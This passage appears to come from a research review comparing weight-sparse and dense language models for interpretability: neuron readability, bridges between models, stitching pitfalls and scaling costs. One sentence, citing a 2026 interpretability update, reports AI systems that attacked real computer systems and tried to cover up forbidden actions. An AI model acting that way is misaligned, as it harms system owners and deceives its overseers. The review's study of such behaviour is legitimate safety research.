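The network did not learn separate circuits even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. The usual account of superposition attributes mixing to a shortage of dimensions, but a shortage of neurons doesn't fully explain the mixing here.

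#### What a sparse model would get right

This network has no small set of connections that computes one AND and ignores the others. Pruning might still find a subset that works, but the subset would be noisier because it would average over fewer neurons. Its boundary would depend on the target loss, and a researcher could easily mistake that boundary for a natural division in the network.

In one sense the network is still a compressed sparse network, because its outputs approximate those of a larger network with a separate neuron for each AND. By studying the larger network, we could learn what the dense network computes, but we would be wrong about how, since no neuron in the dense network computes a single AND. We also couldn't predict the errors that other active inputs cause in the dense network. Similarly, we might use a sparse language model to identify the right intermediate quantities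 in a dense model but be wrong about the mechanism that produces them.

It is unclear how often language models compute in this way. The final layer of Newgas's model has about 10 million weights, so it can learn a separate combination of neurons for every answer. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the final layer learned a similar pattern. Much of the result may therefore reflect what a powerful final layer can extract from almost any random mixture. The dense circuit also depends on having few active inputs. When 10 or more were active at once, the network shifted towards cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

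### Are dense neurons as tangled as the theory assumes?

The theory is most useful if neurons in real dense models are hard to interpret. Several studies from 2026 suggest that many neurons are not hard to interpret, although the studies disagree about to what extent this is true.

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other MLP neurons were held at their average values. They found such a small circuit partly because they measured each neuron before the MLP block mixes the neurons' contributions into its output. Earlier comparisons had used that output, and the change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

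Individual neurons were also informative. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found separate groups of neurons for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. For most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

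But to recover 80% of the model's preference on the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. The string-closing circuit described earlier has nine connections. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and Arora and colleagues' connections are estimated influences between neurons rather than single weights. Even so, a dense circuit can have a manageable number of readable neurons but too many connections to follow by hand.

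#### A different account of compression

Cammarata offers a rival explanation of what happens when a network has too little capacity. He retrained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

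On this account, a dense model leaves out details that a sparse model contains, much as a smaller-scale map does, so studying the dense model cannot recover them. This may also explain why the dense layer in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had such mixed neurons. That layer had to copy another layer's fine distinctions and could not replace them with broader ones.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as natural growth from one concept to its neighbours,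 but a stricter judge might count several jobs.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were mixed. Given a neuron's written description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

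A model that uses a smaller share of its neurons is not necessarily simpler. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense model families. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% when inneratom-ai also counted the neurons available for every token and ranked all the neurons together. A model that uses hundreds of thousands of neurons at once may be hard to understand even if each neuron is readable.

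#### What neurons write

We can also test the theory by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. If that list were an average over 150 unrelated sparse neurons, as in the compressed layer, the neuron would add a little of many unrelated concepts every time it fired. But Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron adding even two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against heavy mixing, although a method that identifies a neuron's main contributions could miss many faint ones.

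They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact is still spread across many neurons, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. A computation can therefore be distributed without being tangled, which people often miss when they contrast sparse networks with tangled ones. In Newgas's network, by contrast, every neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs.

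### If dense neurons are readable

If these findings hold up, researchers can no longer justify sparse models by arguing that each dense neuron represents many unrelated features. A sparse model would then be another network trained on similar data, not the dense model's uncompressed original. Any resemblance between their circuits would have to come from the data, the task and the shared architecture, so researchers would need to test for it one behaviour at a time. The findings may also not extend to every production system. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the leading laboratories do not publish their architectures.

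Weight-sparse models would still have an advantage because they have far fewer connections to check. Even the connection between two readable neurons can be misleading, as it is between "IN" and "utions".

Readable neurons in a dense model would also make it easier to test for circuits found in a sparse one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a separate set of features. These neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Researchers could search a dense model for the string-closing circuit in a similar way. They would look for neurons that respond to an opening quotation mark and distinguish double from single quotes, then change their activations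 and see whether the model closes the string with the wrong mark.

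## Can a learned map between the two models show that they compute alike?

Researchers can also pair a sparse model with a particular dense model and train a map between their activations. Gao and colleagues call such maps *bridges*. In two small experiments, they edited one channel of a sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which changed its predictions. This is good evidence that the dense model represents and uses the same information, but much weaker evidence that both models compute by the same steps. This is because training pushes the sparse model to match the dense one, and a map can fit well even between models that work differently.

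### How a bridge connects two models

The starting point is an existing dense model, whose weights stay fixed. A new weight-sparse model trains alongside it on the same text, with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block. A pair of four-layer models therefore has eight bridges. Each bridge has two parts:

- The *encoder*, f, converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's. It multiplies the stream by a learned matrix and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values.
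- The *decoder*, g, converts the sparse stream back into the dense one by matrix multiplication alone.

Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. These features have to describe the dense model's activations, as an ordinary autoencoder's do, but they also have to serve as the internal state of a working language model, so a small number of weights link one layer's features to the next layer's.

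The training adds three losses to the sparse model's ordinary pretraining loss. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse streams just before block i. The reconstruction loss is

Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

where the error is a normalised squared error, and 0 is perfect. Squared error depends mostly on the largest activations, so a bridge could score well and still garble a small but important signal, such as the type of a quotation mark. The other two losses make this less likely by testing hybrids of the two models. One hybrid starts as the dense model and switches to the sparse model before block i, and the other does the reverse:

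dense to sparse: Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

sparse to dense: Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here y is the dense model's prediction, and KL is the divergence between y and the hybrid's prediction. Sᵢ means running the sparse model from block i to the end, and Dᵢ means the same for the dense model.

### Why single switches are an approximation

If each of three blocks can come from either the dense model (D) or the sparse one (S), there are 2³ = 8 mixtures. DDD and SSS have no switch between models. DDS, DSS, SSD and SDD have one, and DSD and SDS have two. In general, L blocks allow 2^L mixtures, of which only 2L have at most one switch. For eight blocks, that is 16 out of 256.

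Gao and colleagues describe the single-switch runs as a first-order approximation to training on all the mixtures, which they consider ideal. In calculus, a first-order approximation adds up the effects of separate changes and leaves out their interactions. Similarly, single-switch runs test each bridge by itself and leave out how the errors of two bridges combine.

The omitted mixtures include some of the most informative ones. To check that a sparse block does the same job as its dense counterpart, we would want to put it alone into an otherwise dense model, with an encoder before it and a decoder after it. This takes two switches for any block except the first and last. If every bridge were perfect, the run would necessarily succeed, because the two models' activations would correspond exactly at every point. With imperfect bridges, the decoder receives activations that already contain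 the encoder's error, which it was never trained to handle.

### From one sparse channel to a change in the dense model

To edit a feature, Gao and colleagues take two prompts that differ in that feature, such as a string that opens with a double quote and one that opens with a single quote. They record the activation of one sparse channel at every token in both. If a(t) is its activation at token t in the original prompt, a*(t) is its activation in the other prompt, and r is the channel's row of the decoder, the dense model's activations at token t change by

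strength × (a*(t) − a(t)) × r

The strength runs from 0, which means no edit, to 1, which applies the full difference.

Suppose the sparse channel is 2 at a double quote and −2 at a single one, and the dense model has three residual channels, with r = (0.5, 0, −0.25). Switching from the double quote's activation to the single quote's changes the sparse channel by −4, so at full strength the edit changes the three dense channels by −2, 0 and 1. An edit to one sparse channel therefore changes many dense ones, in a pattern that doesn't depend on the other sparse channels because the decoder is linear. The edit changes nothing at tokens where the sparse channel has the same activation in both prompts.

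The procedure also has to correct for scale. Bridges connect the residual streams before normalisation, but the nodes in a sparse circuit are the values that a block reads after normalisation. Suppose values have a typical size of 2 in the sparse stream and 10 in the dense stream. The decoder learns to enlarge everything fivefold. After normalisation, both streams have the same typical size, so the enlargement would make the edit five times too strong. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the decoder's weights by the ratio of the sparse size to the dense size, here 2/10.

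### The two editing experiments

Both experiments use the same four-layer dense model, but each pairs it with a different four-layer sparse model. For each, Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse model to find a circuit for the task, then chose a channel by hand, looking for one that mattered when ablated and seemed to encode the right feature.

The first task was to close a string. The sparse model's circuit resembled the string-closing circuit described earlier, and one channel at the input to the final attention block tracked the type of quote. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved this channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

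In the second task, the model must predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One channel at the input to the final MLP was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. On a prompt that ended in `return True`, the researchers moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the string task. They describe this as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

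The colon edit may have been weaker because it was made later in the model. It changes what the final MLP reads, so it can't undo what earlier blocks have already written in favour of a new line. The dense model may also represent the start of the line in several ways, only one of which the bridge captured, but two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The positions of the edits also limit what the experiments can show. The quote edit comes after six of the dense model's eight blocks and the colon edit after seven, so the experiments test only how the last one or two blocks respond to a signal, not how the earlier blocks produced it.

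### What a good bridge proves

A successful bridge could support three different claims:

- **The information is present.** One can work out the type of quote from the dense model's activations.
- **The dense model uses it.** Changing that information changes the prediction in the expected way.
- **Both models compute by the same steps.** They derive the type of quote, carry it forward and act on it in the same sequence.

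One of these claims can be true when another is false. The length of the previous line might be decodable from a dense model's activations even though the model never uses that length to close a string. If a dense model works out the quote type from many weak cues, editing the result would still change the model's output, just as it does in the sparse model.

The quote experiment supports the first two claims, and the colon experiment supports them less strongly. But researchers didn't need a sparse model to find a direction that changes the quote. They could have subtracted the dense model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other. The bridge's success shows that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a usable direction in the dense one, but the edit didn't use the rest of the sparse circuit.

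Some of the agreement between the two models also comes from the training. Similar activations would be evidence for universality if the models had reached them independently, but the sparse model was trained to reproduce the dense model's activations. For the same reason, a good bridge is little evidence that dense models use the circuits Gao and colleagues found in sparse models trained without bridges. The only link between the bridged and unbridged sparse models is that their string-closing circuits looked alike.

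If the aim is to explain one dense model, however, a close fit is desirable, and there is a good argument that it constrains the steps of the computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note about transcoders, compares them to sorting algorithms. Mergesort and quicksort produce different half-sorted lists, so two sorting algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Bridges impose a similar requirement before every block, so in principle the two models can differ only inside a block. This is a much stricter test than comparing final predictions, but it depends on how closely the activations match.

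### Stitching together models with nothing in common

The hybrid runs are a form of *model stitching*, which joins parts of two networks with a small trained layer. Many researchers have taken a successful stitch as a sign that the two networks contain similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that this inference can be badly wrong.

One of their networks learned to distinguish ten plain colours and was never trained on digits. Another learned to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, with 99% accuracy. They joined the start of the colour network to the end of the digit network, then trained only the linear layer between them, using patches of colour. The combined network identified the colours with 100% accuracy wherever they joined the two.

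Smith and colleagues also got stitching to work without the first network. They replaced its activations with ten random lists of numbers, one per class, and added noise to create many examples of each. Stitching worked until the noise made the classes overlap. They conclude that it succeeds largely because the activations form separate clusters, which lets a linear layer move the cluster for "red" to the region that the second network classifies as 0. They also joined a network to itself so that it labelled each 0 as 1, each 1 as 2, and so on.

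A task with two possible answers is especially easy to stitch. If double-quoted and single-quoted strings form two clusters in the sparse model, a linear decoder can map each cluster to the right place in the dense model, however the sparse model produced them. Stitching is also easier close to the output. When Smith and colleagues stitched random clusters into a network trained on photographs, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest positions and above 96% at the four later ones. The two bridge edits are close to the output, where stitching provides less evidence that the models compute alike.

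Bridges do have to meet a higher standard than these stitches, and relabelling a few clusters would not be enough to meet it. The hybrids must reproduce the dense model's probabilities for every possible next token across ordinary code, while the stitched networks only had to choose from a fixed set of classes. The hybrids must also do this from every block and in both directions, and the reconstruction loss requires the activations to match as well.

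*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) offers a more general reply. It attributes the misleading results to the fact that standard stitching does not test which input changes a network ignores. For example, a new background colour should barely affect a digit network but strongly affect a colour network, so a comparison that includes such changes could expose the difference. The paper also argues that matching only the outputs is too lenient, while matching the activations at the join is too strict because later layers may ignore some differences. It proposes training the join so that the later layers also behave as they do in the original network. Bridge training matches both outputs and activations, and it could add this requirement on the later layers.

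### Maps that do the computation themselves

A flexible enough map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto every network that solves that task. One assumption is that the network's activations never lose information about the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the proposed algorithm on it, and write back activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer.

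The researchers also tested this on the John-and-Mary task with Pythia models. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name. The researchers took the part of one prompt's mapped activations that should encode this order, substituted it into another prompt's mapped activations, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it would under the algorithm. With a powerful nonlinear map, the answer changed this way every time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task.

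The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and the map's score during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. The bridge decoders are linear, and the encoders are linear except for a step that selects the largest entries. The proof therefore doesn't show that bridges are uninformative.

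The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, because networks may encode some information nonlinearly. They found that testing on unfamiliar cases helps, since the map scored poorly when the test prompts contained only names absent from its training data.

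Restricting the bridges to linear maps still leaves the sparse model itself flexible. Its attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, and training fits their weights to the dense model. Even with simple bridges, a sparse block could therefore produce the right activations by a different method from the dense model's.

### The same activations by different steps

Olah shows how this can happen within a single block. A toy network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these neurons. But when one list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, is repeated until it makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an extra unit that recognises this list and outputs all of it. Its output is correct, but the original network has no such unit.

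The transcoder learns the extra unit because its training penalises active units, and one special unit incurs a smaller penalty than three general ones. A bridged sparse model is instead limited mainly in how many weights it can use, and nobody has worked out which shortcuts this favours. Repetition could matter here too, because the Python text that Gao and colleagues use includes a lot of deliberately repetitive code.

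One possible remedy is to compare how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. A small change to the second number does not affect the first output in the original network, but it does in the transcoder with the extra unit. When Olah penalised such differences, the extra unit disappeared. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition creates many small responses that serve no purpose.

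Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a transcoder recovers a layer's true units by training one to imitate a layer of their activation-sparse language model, whose neurons they already knew. The conditions were close to ideal, since the transcoder had the same number of units as the layer and the same limit on how many could be active at once. Its outputs were almost perfect, with a normalised error of 0.01. But when they paired each neuron with the transcoder unit whose output weights were most similar, the average cosine similarity was only 0.71. An autoencoder that reconstructed the layer's outputs without seeing its inputs scored 0.47. Learning to imitate a computation therefore identifies its parts better than learning to reconstruct its outputs does, but a transcoder can imitate a layer with an error of 1% and still have substantially different units.

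#### Skipping a step

The steps can differ more when an imitation can skip layers. Each unit in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that such transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

The demonstration uses a two-layer network that takes four inputs and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer evaluates each pair, and the second combines the results. The transcoder reproduced every output using only units that read from the first layer, some of which wrote the final answer directly. Activating another unit in the second layer would add to the sparsity penalty, whereas an already active unit can write to further layers with little added penalty.

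Preliminary evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in language models. When a Gemma model continued the text of a software licence, a cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the words. Separate transcoders for each layer suggested that the model combined memory with general knowledge of grammar. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, so either account could be right.

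Bridges make this shortcut harder but may not rule it out. The sparse model has the same sequence of blocks as the dense one and has to match it between blocks. Suppose the sparse model computes the final answer one block early and stores it in a spare channel. The encoder then has to predict that channel from the dense model's two intermediate results. The answer is whether both are true, which a linear map can't compute exactly. If each result is true half the time, independently of the other, the best linear prediction is −0.25 when neither is true, 0.25 when one is, and 0.75 when both are. This explains two thirds of the variance in the answer. The remaining third would be an error in only one channel out of many, so it might barely increase the reconstruction loss.

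### Agreement on familiar text

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) documented this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, before weight-sparse transformers were available. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep, and then simplified the second layer's attention.

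Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions left nearly all the predictions unchanged on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single token, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have underestimated the original in the first case and overestimated it in the second. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

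A bridged sparse model may hold up better than the four-dimensional version, because it learns to match the dense model throughout training, while the four-dimensional version came from a sample of 1,000 sequences after training had finished. Researchers could test this with the bracket task by lengthening a nested list until the dense model closes it wrongly, then checking whether the bridged sparse model starts to fail at about the same length.

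### Controls that would strengthen the evidence

No one appears to have run further bridge experiments since November 2025. The replication with simple English stories included code for training bridges but reported no results from it. In the closest later work, Korznikov and colleagues went in the opposite direction, compressing a sparse layer into a dense one. The evidence for bridges therefore still consists of two edits to one small dense model, although Gao and colleagues hope to use bridges on narrow tasks that matter for safety.

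A dense model with random weights would serve as a baseline. If a sparse model and its bridges can fit the random model about as accurately as a trained one, a low error is weak evidence of shared computation. Researchers could also compare the bridge's edit with the direction they get by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from those on the other. If the sparse channel isolates the type of quote, the bridge's edit should have fewer side effects than that direction, such as changing when the model closes the string.

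Another control is to bridge several sparse models, trained with different random seeds, to the same dense model. If their circuits for a task follow different steps, they can't all describe how the dense model does it. Gao and colleagues already have two sparse models bridged to one dense model, so they could begin by comparing the string-closing circuits in both. They could also run the mixtures of sparse and dense blocks that training left out, especially those that insert a single sparse block into the dense model.

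To test whether the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse circuit, researchers could change the opening quotation mark in the prompt, run the dense model, and use the encoders to translate its activations into sparse channels before each block. If it does follow them, the channel for quote type should change after the same block as in the sparse model, and the channel for the closing quote should change only after the attention head has copied the type forward. Restoring the quote-type channel to its old value should then prevent the closing-quote channel from changing. This test needs encoders that are accurate for those channels, so researchers would have to report each channel's error as well as the average.

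Researchers also need to test the method on dense models whose algorithms they already understand. The modular addition networks are good candidates, because the clock and pizza formulas predict different scores for the same sums. Researchers could bridge one sparse model to a network whose scores fit the clock formula and another to a network whose scores fit the pizza formula. If both sparse models ended up with the same circuit, that would show that bridging can miss the kind of difference it is meant to detect.

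## How far do findings from small sparse models reach frontier models?

Even if small sparse and dense models shared every circuit, researchers would still need a reason to expect the same circuits in frontier models. Frontier models are far larger than any weight-sparse model with readable circuits, do much harder tasks, and go through kinds of training that most sparse models have not. Sparse training also takes so much compute that researchers cannot close the gap simply by building a bigger sparse model.

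### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run. If the dense model takes a day to train, the sparse one would take from about three months to almost three years on the same hardware.

Graphics processors get most of their speed from units called tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once without skipping the zeros. A block can measure 128 by 256, and the processor copies it from neighbouring locations in memory. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 32,768 weights contains about 33 of these, but the tensor cores take as long to multiply it as they would a full block.

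The alternative is to pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the processor's general-purpose units. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. By that ratio, skipping the zeros should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow, and Gao and colleagues report savings only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. They also tried a regular pattern that tensor cores support, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed, and the gain was usually smaller.

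Training is also inefficient. Because any zero weight may become nonzero again, the procedure has to compute an update for every weight. A layer with a million possible connections needs a million updates even if only a thousand connections are nonzero. The optimiser also keeps running averages for all million, and training suffered when Gao and colleagues discarded most of them. Removing the weights gradually would take a great deal of compute at a larger scale, although some schedules that removed them quickly gave a similar final loss.

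Better engineering could reduce the multiplier, since the team trained its models without the faster sparse routines it had written. But Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones even on purpose-built chips. Each scattered weight needs its own route from memory to an arithmetic unit, and the wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. They conclude that their method will not be able to produce an interpretable frontier model or fully explain an existing one.

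### Differences in scale and kind

Circuits became harder to read once models had more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and more efficient training would not fix that. DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, roughly a thousand times as many as those sparse models had. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large even if the method scales well, because the method describes a model one weight at a time. People might then need AI systems to read the circuits for them. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

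The 20 tasks are far simpler than complex behaviour, since each is a two-way choice determined by an earlier part of a short Python snippet. In one, the model chooses `enumerate` if a loop has two variables and `range` if it has one. A circuit for this task only has to favour one word over the other, so it can leave out whatever makes both words plausible there and thousands of other tokens implausible.

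The behaviours that laboratories most want to explain are quite different from closing a string. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Knowing how a model closes a string might explain one small part of how it writes an exploit, but would do little to explain why it wrote one.

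Laboratories do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so part of the comparison must rely on open ones. DeepSeek has documented its mixture-of-experts design and how it used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to write out long reasoning. OpenAI describes reasoning models as having an incentive to explain their work on the way to an answer. Most of the weight-sparse models discussed so far were trained only to predict text, although the small Lean models also went through reinforcement learning.

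Each of these differences could affect whether a circuit carries over:

- **Reinforcement learning** may rearrange what a model learned from text. Senthil Kumar cites research in which fine-tuning preserved a circuit's function but changed the heads involved, and a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning spread the estimated importance for a behaviour over more of a model's connections.
- **Long reasoning** puts part of the computation into text that the model writes and then reads. A circuit for predicting one token covers one step out of hundreds or thousands.
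- **Mixture-of-experts layers** could actually help, because a model that uses only some of its weights at a time may have less need to mix several computations in the same ones. Gao and colleagues would like to train weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models for this reason, and because they should be cheaper.

### A series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level

Since they can't build a sparse frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020. They call these "model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. Researchers could use the circuit motifs they find in these models to decide what to look for in frontier models.

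GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If the multiplier of 100 to 1,000 stayed the same at that size, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is comparable to the training compute of frontier models from a few years ago. Newer data and methods can reach GPT-3's level with less compute, so a large laboratory could afford such a model, but it would be an expensive research tool.

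The plan assumes that circuits can stay readable far beyond the present limit, and that the motifs recur in dense models and at larger scales. Evidence from dense models makes the second assumption plausible for the broad steps of a computation, but much less plausible for individual heads and neurons. The motifs would also have to persist through any training a frontier model receives after learning to predict text. The original GPT-3 was not trained to refuse requests or reason at length, so a sparse equivalent might have no circuits for these behaviours.

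The catalogue could be useful even if many of its motifs do not recur, because a wrong suggestion leads only to a failed search. A motif so general that it seems to turn up everywhere is a greater risk. For example, "find an earlier token and copy something from it" describes much of what attention heads do. A motif is worth searching for only if it predicts something more specific, as the averaging step in the bracket circuit predicted errors on long lists.

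Gao and colleagues presented this series as future work, and OpenAI said in November 2025 that it hoped to scale the technique. The later weight-sparse studies described earlier used small networks and did not attempt anything similar.

### A sparse model of one narrow behaviour

Gao and colleagues also suggest explaining less of a frontier model. They would bridge a sparse model to it, but train the pair only on text about a narrow, important topic, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They hope the result could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

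This would save a lot of compute only if a narrow behaviour needs a small part of the model's computation, and refusal might need a large part. A model has to understand the situation a user describes in order to help a locked-out tenant but refuse a burglar who asks much the same question. The bridged sparse model has to match the frontier model's activations before every block, and those activations contain much of this understanding. So the sparse model might need broad abilities of its own, even though researchers only want to explain one decision.

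Training on narrow text also makes it harder to know whether the explanation holds for other text. A sparse model that reproduces refusals to one style of request could fail when the wording changes, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified models did on new bracket patterns. That would be a problem for a safety case, which has to cover requests nobody has tried yet.

Refusal is easier to study than deception because it is easy to produce and recognise. To study deception, researchers need examples in which the model's output conflicts with what it internally represents as true, and finding out what it represents is part of the problem. A sensible first attempt would therefore be to explain refusal in an open model with a few billion parameters. The published bridge experiments so far involve a four-layer model and two coding tasks.

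### Testing interpretability tools on known units

Researchers can also use sparse models to test methods for extracting features, even if dense models don't share the same circuits. Nobody knows the true units of computation in a dense model, so researchers can't check whether the features they extract from one are the right ones. In a sparse model whose neurons already have clear meanings, they can compare the extracted features with the neurons.

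Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison in the experiment described earlier, where a transcoder's units matched the true neurons more closely than a sparse autoencoder's did. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, or angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in the model's 256-dimensional stream would score about 0.24, so both tools found real structure, but neither came close to recovering the neurons exactly.

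The autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, so the error alone would not have revealed the poor match. The transcoder also scored better at two other sparsity levels and with two other designs, each with three random seeds. The scores may be slightly too high, because one extracted feature can count as the closest match for several neurons.

It is less clear whether the ranking applies to dense models. The sparse layer's output is a sum of exactly eight neurons' contributions, the form both tools assume, and the tools had the right settings. A dense layer may not have this form, and nobody would know the right settings for it. Poor results in the sparse model are therefore more informative than good ones, because a tool that misses the units under favourable conditions is unlikely to find them under worse ones.

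Weight-sparse models could serve as a similar test for circuit-finding methods. A good method should recover the nine edges of the string-closing circuit. It should also find no compact circuit for a nonsense task like Drori's, which the intact model doesn't do.

### Methods that start from the dense model

To reduce the compute needed for sparse training, OpenAI sees two options: developing more efficient ways to train interpretable models, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Two methods from August 2026 take the second approach without training a separate sparse model.

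#### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a new set of units between A and B, each of which reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B.

Suppose a unit reads input 3 with a weight of 0.5 and input 7 with a weight of −1, and writes to output 2 with a weight of 2 and to output 9 with a weight of 1. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the unit's activation is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so it adds 2 to output 2 and 1 to output 9. The unit contributes to four weights in W. For example, it contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the weight from input 3 to output 2. The sum of all the units' contributions approximates W.

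The procedure fixes the total number of nonzero weights in A and B, then tries to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a list of activations that the matrix receives on ordinary text. This makes the approximation most accurate for the inputs that the model actually encounters. A version that uses no text at all treats every direction of input as equally important.

Yan and colleagues then rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked ones, setting the others to their average activations. They compared the method with transcoders and with Bushnaq and colleagues' way of dividing up weights, using replacements that damaged the model's predictions by nearly the same amount. Yan and colleagues' method needed less than 1% as much data and generally reached the same performance with fewer connections. Exact factorisations with dense connections did not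 give the same advantage, so sparsity contributes to it.

The largest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B, but the experiments on it replaced only one matrix at a time. Only the GPT-2 Small experiments replaced all 48 of the model's attention and MLP matrices at once, and this required fine-tuning the nonzero values because the errors from separate replacements add up. The Qwen3.5-27B results therefore concern one piece of the model's computation, with everything else still dense.

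The method roughly preserves the original model's outputs, but the units it finds may not be the ones the model uses. Many pairs of matrices have nearly the same product, and the method selects a pair with few connections. A good way to check whether it selects the right pair would be to test it on a network whose units are known.

#### Moving a behaviour into fewer connections

Circuit Condensation, Senthil Kumar's method described earlier, prunes a model's connections and trains a small add-on (a low-rank adapter) to compensate, while the original weights stay frozen. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining connections. The procedure keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text (a measure of prediction error) rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

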